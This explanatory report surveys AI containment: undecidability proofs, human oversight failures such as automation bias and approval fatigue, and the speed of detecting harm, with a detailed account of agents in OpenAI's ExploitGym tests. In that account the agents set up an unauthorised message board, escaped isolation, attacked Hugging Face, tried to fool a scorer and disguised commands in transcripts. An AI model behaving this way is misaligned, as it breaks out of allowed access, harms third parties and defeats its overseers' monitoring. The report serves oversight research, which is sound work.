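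*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this to an AI far more intelligent than any human.

1. To contain such a machine, a control strategy must block it whenever it would harm humans and allow it to act otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will cause harm when given input D.
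2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful act.
4. A procedure that could always decide whether programs cause harm could therefore decide whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that impossible.

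They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. To apply the proof to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful operation that finishes in finite time.

The proof is valid, but it uses an unusually demanding definition of containment. The definition excludes a strategy that blocks every harmful program and a few harmless ones, even though most people would call that very good containment.

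It is easy to write a program on which a perfect checker would get stuck. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is true. A cautious overseer could refuse to run it and would lose very little.

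### Rice's theorem and Yampolskiy's claim

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from stopping to behaviour in general. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples of such properties. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or contains an instruction to delete files.

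Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* to show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs. Unlike Alfonseca and colleagues, they see this as a reason to change how people build the models.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a broader conclusion, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he combines formal results with other researchers' arguments, including the view that confining a powerful AI to an isolated environment is unlikely to work. He notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. He also imagines an order to disobey, which an AI cannot obey without disobeying. This example rules out perfect obedience to every possible order, but people cannot follow that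 order either, and the example has no bearing on whether people can switch the AI off.

Yampolskiy may still be right about the most capable future systems. An AI that can deceive its overseers, find flaws in its confinement and act faster than they do might well escape their control. But that claim depends on the system's abilities and circumstances, and it needs evidence beyond undecidability, which would apply equally to a harmless system that could run any program.

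### What undecidability leaves open

An overseer rarely needs a procedure that is right about every program. Pérez-Acle shows that running a program will eventually expose any violation of a rule such as "never perform this action", but no method can confirm every program that complies. A checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe can therefore be trusted when it approves a program, though it will also reject some safe ones. The eBPF verifier takes this approach with small programs that extend the core of an operating system.

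The drawback is that it also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on simplified machines small enough to classify completely. A crude checker, which rejected anything containing the forbidden action, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods can do much better. On 483,641 very short programs, they settled 98.2% of cases for the same kind of rule and were never wrong. For a confidentiality rule, which forbids a program's published output from depending on a secret, they settled only 42.6% of the cases whose true answer was known.

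Any reliable checker will fail to approve some safe programs. For each one, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for proof that the checker has approved it and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. The checker can never approve this program, so the program never acts and is therefore safe. It is only slightly longer than the checker. Rejecting this program is unlikely to matter in practice. Rejecting useful programs is a more serious loss, but the theorem doesn't determine how many of them a checker rejects.

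Another way to avoid these limits is to build systems that people can verify. Melo and colleagues propose combining operations that engineers have already proved safe and requiring that the system always stop. Similarly, with proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that the recipient can check. This moves the difficult work from the overseer to the developer. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, while people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics and poverty.

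The worry that restricted systems would be less useful is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof. A system that cannot run every possible program might still design a vaccine, and nobody has shown that the most useful systems must be unverifiable. However, nobody has built a verified system that comes close to the abilities of current AI models, so at present, using only verified systems would mean giving up most of what makes those models valuable.

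The remaining option is to limit running time. If a program can take at most a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps in an isolated environment to see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The overseer may therefore need about as much computing time as the system it oversees, and users have to wait. The fact that all real computers are finite doesn't help much, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

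Short tests often work on programs that nobody designed to defeat them. Pérez-Acle found that about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These results are somewhat reassuring about accidents, but much less so about an AI system that recognises a test and waits for it to end.

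All three escapes depend on a correct model of the world, though to different degrees. Pérez-Acle describes his forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm", so someone has to decide which events to forbid. A checker might prove that an agent never deletes a patient's record, but the agent could still enter the wrong dose in it. Designing a system to be verifiable has the same weakness, because a proof covers only the properties that engineers wrote down. That is enough for a car's fuel injection, but no one can describe a hospital or an economy as completely as an engine.

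A time limit can stop a program without a theory of harm, but it doesn't stop the program's effects. An agent may take two seconds to send an email that causes trouble for months. Running the agent in isolation first helps only if the simulated environment, including the people who receive the email, responds as the real one would.

### What recent proofs assume

Whether verification is possible depends heavily on the kind of system being checked. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking a behavioural property over every possible input is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For feed-forward neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of calculations, the same check is NP-hard. An answer can always be found in principle for these networks, but no known method finds it quickly for every large one. Both results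 are worst-case, so they don't rule out a quick answer for a particular network.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) examines whether an AI will keep accepting correction and shutdown. If an attacker can modify the AI in any way, no procedure can decide this in general, but an auditor can certify safety over a fixed number of steps with an efficient randomised procedure. Nayebi also designs an agent that ranks deference to humans and access to the off switch above its ordinary task, and proves a limit on how often it breaks the safety rules when it has learned its goals only approximately. The proof that people benefit on balance assumes that they switch the agent off whenever their information suggests they should, which a tired or overloaded overseer may not do.

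*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that can rewrite themselves, arguing that nobody can decide in general whether such a system will keep a safe property after it changes. It also argues that supervision by another AI doesn't help, because a weaker supervisor misses too much and one strong enough for the job must itself be a self-modifying system that nobody can verify.

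The weak point in this dilemma is the assumption that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A person with a pocket calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding those two numbers took a supercomputer. Research on scalable oversight, which develops methods for weaker overseers to supervise more capable AI systems, tries to use this difference.

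Proofs in this area also depend on assumptions. A known result limits how briefly an overseer can check a computation that relies on outside answers, such as human judgements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) lists the ways researchers have avoided this limit. Some assume that two AI systems debate and that one of them is honest. Others assume a "robust" computation, roughly one whose result survives a few wrong answers. The paper's own method relies on a trusted party to sign the outside answers. Each approach can work if its assumption holds, but the assumption may be as hard for an overseer to check as the original claim.

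People who check claims also make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose that, counting both kinds of error, a false claim passes each check 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, it passes five checks with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If the same misunderstanding causes the error every time, the probability stays at 20% however often the person repeats the check. Only experiments with real overseers can show which figure is closer to reality.

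The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) need only one AI system to do the proving. They assume either a robust computation or outside answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern. The overseer must also have a description of the computation, even if carrying out the computation would take too long. The paper leaves open what happens when the overseer has no such description, as when people ask an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves.

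## How well people monitor automated systems

Human monitoring depends on attention and judgement. Psychologists have measured both since the Second World War, mainly in people who watch radar screens, cockpit instruments and control panels. They found that people overlook rare events, trust a machine over their own instruments, and lose skills they no longer use. Newer experiments show similar problems in people who oversee AI, along with a habit of approving requests without reading them.

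### Falling vigilance

British airmen who searched for submarines by radar during the Second World War tended to miss more of them as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Each volunteer sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step every second. Twelve times every half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key.

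Volunteers missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half-hour, and more than one in four after that. The jumps were easy to see, and the volunteers had nothing else to do. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance, so shorter shifts are a simple way to prevent this kind of decline.

Shorter shifts may not help when people miss an event because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, partly because people who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer sooner. So the less often a system fails, the more likely its overseer is to miss a failure.

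### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence that contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 on 80 students doing a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The experimenters warned them that the aid, unlike the gauges, was sometimes wrong.

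When the gauges showed a problem that the automated aid did not flag, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, expertise gave radiologists some protection against misleading automated advice, but even the most experienced got most of the misleading cases wrong. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

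People can become less careful when their automated tools improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment revisited in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications each. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI assistant spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a lower-quality one. Not checking a tool that is usually right can be a sensible way to save time, unless its few errors have very serious consequences. The person skipping the check often cannot tell which cases those are.

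### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, but the machine now does the work that used to provide it. The failures left to the operator are also likely to be the hardest ones. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned by running the plant by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

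Bainbridge also pointed out that a company often installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. In real time, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Wiener's worry about speed leads to the same conclusion, but in Bainbridge's account the operator gets worse at the job even if the machine never gets faster.

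A 2025 study in Poland suggests how much skill doctors can lose after they start using AI. Doctors at four centres began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients, compared with 22.4% in the three months after, when they worked without the AI. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in who came for the procedure might explain some of the fall.

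Shaping Tomorrow's *Competence Debt* (2026) describes randomised trials of shorter tasks by Dubey and colleagues, with 1,222 participants. AI help improved people's performance while they had it, but once it was gone they did significantly worse and gave up sooner. The effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes, mostly in people who had asked for direct answers. People are unlikely to forget a skill that quickly, so these trials probably measured a loss of effort more than the slow decline that Bainbridge had in mind.

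The slow decline may also be hard to notice. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI improved their performance while eroding their expertise. A hospital that tracks only its results would see the improvement but not the erosion until the AI failed and the specialists had to work alone.

### Approval fatigue

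Many AI agents ask permission as they work, which creates a problem that Bainbridge's operators rarely had. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of these requests, but most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

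Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A second AI system that automatically reviews each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

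Fatigue only partly explains why testers failed to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some may not have recognised the danger, and none were working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than an ordinary user would.

The result also suited Anthropic, which published it while making the automatic check the default. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. Still, the gap is too large for the choice of testers alone to explain.

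Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so a rough estimate is that using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the check alone. Testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 if the two made mistakes independently, so the commands that got past the check may have been harder for people too. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11%. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

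People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. This may be partly because people have more opinions about plans. But plans also come up less often, and readers can see from them what the agent is trying to do.

According to an Anthropic summary reposted by CFA UK, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the work and intervening, which spares them approval fatigue but relies more on their vigilance.

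### What a human overseer adds

Many governments nevertheless require a person to oversee important automated decisions. The EU's AI Act does so for high-risk systems, although Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider its approach ill-suited to agents meant to work largely on their own. In a 2022 critique, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do what most of the policies ask. In his view, the policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human overseer falsely reassures the public and can take the blame when something goes wrong.

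Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead. His proposal leaves open the possibility that oversight can work, but nobody should take that for granted.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. A person can take over when the AI reaches its limits, catch its errors, or achieve "synergy", where the two together do better than either would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found no synergy on average in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

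For example, a person who is right 70% of the time might work with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and together they might reach 85%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The meta-analysis found such losses mainly when the AI was better than the person at the task. When the person was better, the combination tended to do better than either alone, presumably because people who know a task well can tell when to ignore the AI's advice.

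The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a human reviewer now lowers average accuracy more often than it did then. Reviewers may still be worth having, because average accuracy treats every mistake alike, and stopping one disaster may outweigh wrongly overruling ten harmless decisions. But this argument requires evidence that reviewers do stop disasters, and the results of the experiment with the 1,053 testers are not encouraging.

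### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents combine all of these problems. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each request, following a plan with many steps and anticipating side effects. The information they need is spread across the agent's tools, messages and chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts), and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. Users respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

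Mitchell and colleagues argue that these shortcuts get worse with use. The more the agent does, the less its user practises the task and the less they know about the current state of the work, so they become less likely to notice an error and less able to fix one.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop between careless approval and training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write summaries that way, which makes careless approval still more likely. They don't demonstrate this loop in a deployed agent, but each step is plausible, and they cite evidence that users prefer and trust AI models that flatter them.

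They propose six kinds of remedy and recommend using several at once.

| Remedy | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Automation bias |
| Decision design | Agents ask only about decisions that need human judgement, or present related changes together | Approval fatigue |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, or plant known errors | Unnoticed loss of attention |
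| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Falling vigilance |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the output | Pressure to approve |

Some of these remedies conflict with each other. Strategic friction makes users stop and think, but if every action triggers it, they will probably learn to click through it too. It therefore depends on decision design to limit interruptions. Behavioural monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a reviewer who knows that the employer times reviews can leave the window open longer.

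One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is persuasive, but the second is less certain because the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often seem to have adapted somewhat. Nobody has shown, however, that they interrupt at the right moments.

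Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but note that users seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it came with an explanation. They also reject the view that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that view relies on future progress and, in part, on user approvals, which they consider unreliable.

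The paper's evidence is uneven. Research on automation bias goes back decades, but much of what the paper cites on long-term decline consists of self-reports and small, recent studies. The evidence supports regular practice without AI, which takes few resources, more clearly than it supports the claim that overseeing agents inevitably makes people worse at oversight.

Anthropic's automatic check is close to one of their suggestions, that machines should handle checks that don't require judgement. It removes most of the requests that cause approval fatigue. However, it does not help users build or keep their skills, and users who see even less of the agent's work may be less prepared for the requests that still reach them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

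### A staffing example

Even if reviewers were perfectly attentive, a company could need thousands of them to check its agents' consequential actions. Suppose it runs 30,000 agents and each takes six such actions an hour, for a total of 180,000 an hour. If each action takes one minute to review, the company needs 180,000 ÷ 60 = 3,000 reviewers on duty at any time. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40 hours would take 12,600 employees, not counting holiday cover.

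Now add an automatic filter, and assume that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The filter catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each hour then looks like this:

- Harmful actions: 180,000 ÷ 10,000 = 18
- Harmful actions flagged: 18 × 0.99 = about 18
- Harmless actions flagged: 179,982 × 0.01 = about 1,800
- Reviewers needed at five minutes an alert: about 1,800 × 5 ÷ 60 = 150

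The filter has cut the number of reviewers by 95%. It is right 99% of the time, but harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones that reviewers still see about 100 false alarms for each real case. Each reviewer handles 12 alerts an hour and sees about one real case in an eight-hour shift.

These are nearly the conditions in which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of the tools. If the reviewers missed the same share of harmful actions, they would approve more than five an hour, about 30 times as many as the filter misses. Cutting the filter's false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the staff to about 17 and leave only 10 false alarms for each real case. But a filter adjusted to flag fewer harmless actions usually misses more harmful ones.

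The number of agents in the example is realistic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reviewing a billion decisions at one minute each would have taken about 22,000 people working around the clock all month.

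An automatic monitor examines every action before it happens. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, so people see between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

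Fifty cases a week is few enough to investigate carefully, so Anthropic has avoided being flooded with false alarms. In exchange, its reviewers depend almost entirely on other machines to pick the right 50. The published figures don't show how many of the other 99,950 were harmful, and a person would have to read a sample of them to find out.

Individual employees face a smaller version of the same problem. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an Anthropic report on its own workforce, in which "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI) rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. By August, the company's AI agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce, according to Inc. Russia's account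 of the same report.

Careful review slows work down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80% of the delays in Anthropic's sessions came from agents waiting for a person. (Business Today gives the figure as 80% of all session time, a much stronger claim.) The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has also become the constraint on software development at Anthropic. If writing a program took eight hours and reviewing it took two, an agent that wrote it instantly would make the whole job at most five times faster, and any further gain would require shortening the review.

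### When human review helps

People can still find rare problems under the right conditions. In a Swedish trial whose first results were published in 2023, 80,033 women had mammograms. For half of the women, AI sorted the images by risk, and one radiologist read most of the images while two read the riskiest. For the other half, two radiologists read every image without AI. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the other group, with 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. Cancer was even rarer in this trial than harmful actions were among the alerts in the staffing example, but the radiologists were specialists looking at good images, and later tests could confirm or correct their suspicions.

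When a coding agent asks for permission to act, the programmer usually sees one line of code, has a few seconds to spare and may never learn whether approving it was a mistake. Human review seems most useful for decisions that are rare, can wait, and matter enough to justify an hour of an expert's time. The expert also needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the original records or an independent test. Deleting a company's customer database could meet these conditions, since someone can confirm that a backup exists before approving the deletion.

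Reviewers can also oversee agents outside the moment of approval. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, describes three practices for overseeing agents: auditing finished work, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent. An audit gives reviewers more time than an approval request does, and they can focus on a sample small enough to read properly. But it comes after the agent has acted, so its value depends on how soon reviewers do it.

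## How quickly harmful actions by AI agents are detected

Only a few incidents, which all became public in 2026, show how long AI developers take to learn that their agents have done harm. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to find out that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen warning signs since May.

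### How developers observe running agents

Most observation starts with logs, the records that software keeps of its activity. For an AI agent, the most informative log is the transcript, which contains its commands, their results and often its chain of thought. A transcript can show what the agent was trying to do, but it may be extremely long, and it is useless until a person or machine reads it.

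An agent may also falsify its transcript. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as others, though only on a small scale. OpenAI said in its own technical report, published the same day, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a separate record that the agents could not alter.

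Network records show which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent, but reveal little about why. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's analysis, reports that the agents in the intrusion passed instructions and stolen data through well-known public websites. A security system that looks for suspicious destinations would have found none. The agents had also encoded the data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered.

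Automatic alerts save people from reading all the records themselves. Software compares the records with a set of rules, or with normal behaviour, and notifies someone when they don't match. It can miss behaviour that nobody anticipated, and making it more sensitive produces more of the false alarms that wear reviewers out. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack. According to noze, however, the warnings were not given enough priority, so nobody connected them while the attack was going on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorted the warnings and linked related ones, though apparently it did so late.

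Alerts can't reliably show what happened or why, so people have to investigate. Investigators can work this out, but they are slow and tend to look only where something has already gone wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour back to the agents' training, could take weeks or months.

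The people an agent harms may notice something that its developer missed, but they may not know whose agent it was. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model the system used.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

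According to METR, the experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up on an internal OpenAI service, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

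These are the main events, with times in UTC. They come from OpenAI's report, except for the end of the attack, which noze takes from Hugging Face's report.

- About 26 May: An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and notices unauthorised internet access.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
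- 5 July: Agents have overloaded the internal service. Responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in, take the service offline and fix the weaknesses they know about.
- 7 July: Cybersecurity tests resume.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11 July, 04:38: Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server.
- 13 July, 14:14: The agents take their last recorded action, after Hugging Face's security team has cut off network access.
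- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data.
- 19 July, 12:03: A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and informs the company.

Hugging Face was therefore the first to notice the attack itself. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits the times above. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a cybersecurity course, confirms that Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it.

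OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by accident. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had, because the attacker had used them. Without the separate attack on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have identified the connection themselves.

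### Warnings and unread records

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The failure to act seems to have mattered more. On 27 June the alert worked, and responders correctly identified both the test and the improvised message board. They partly understood the problem, but the people on call decided to let the test continue.

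OpenAI intervened eight days later, but it seems to have treated the incident mainly as a software fault. It removed the access that agents had abused and reported the weakness to the service's developer. But the agents still had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained one of the models to be especially persistent. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or how important it was, when the service failed in July. Yet its own responders had identified the board in June. A faster alert would not have fixed this, because the information had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

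OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, from which it could have learned much more. The agents did little to hide their intentions in them. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI already had software that monitored the chain of thought of some agents, mainly those that did coding work inside the company, but it had not set the software up to monitor these tests. As a result, nobody read the most revealing evidence until after the attack.

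Reviewing the records afterwards was also hard. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an openly available model that it could run on its own computers.

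Harm can continue after an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Detection lags compared

Breaches by Anthropic's agents had gone unnoticed for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. It disclosed these incidents on 30 July, and the earliest dated from April. The timing suggests that Anthropic found them after OpenAI's incident prompted it to search old records.

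Another case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent gained access on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government did on 10 September.

The table separates detection from attribution (someone works out whose agent took the harmful action) and notification (those affected, or the public, find out). All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Harmful action | Detection | Attribution | Notification | Delay to detection | Delay to notification |
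|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, as Hugging Face handled it | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July, with OpenAI | 16 July (public) | At most 2.4 days | 5 days |
| Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI handled it | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | 8 days | 9 days |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | No separate date | 10 September | 44–74 days | 84 days |
| Earliest Anthropic incident | April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July (public) | At most 91–120 days | 91–120 days |

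Some delays are given as ranges because exact dates are missing. In the Medicare case, the access occurred on 18 June and OpenAI learned of it at some point in August, 44 to 74 days later. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

The detection time also depends on the starting date. Counting from the first warning in late May, OpenAI took about 55 days to discover what its agents were doing outside the company. This count is arguably fairer to Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by following up the warning.

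Even Hugging Face's response, the fastest in the table, came too late to prevent serious damage. OpenAI reported that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have had to notice the intrusion on a Saturday, understand it, decide what to do and intervene, all within that time.

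### How far the evidence goes

The Hugging Face incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and the model behind most of the attack was a prototype it did not intend to release. In preliminary experiments afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup it uses in its products. This suggests that such attacks would be rarer in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about how soon anyone would notice one.

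OpenAI is also the main source of information about the warnings it missed. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own response, so it cannot confirm what staff knew in May and June. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the attack.

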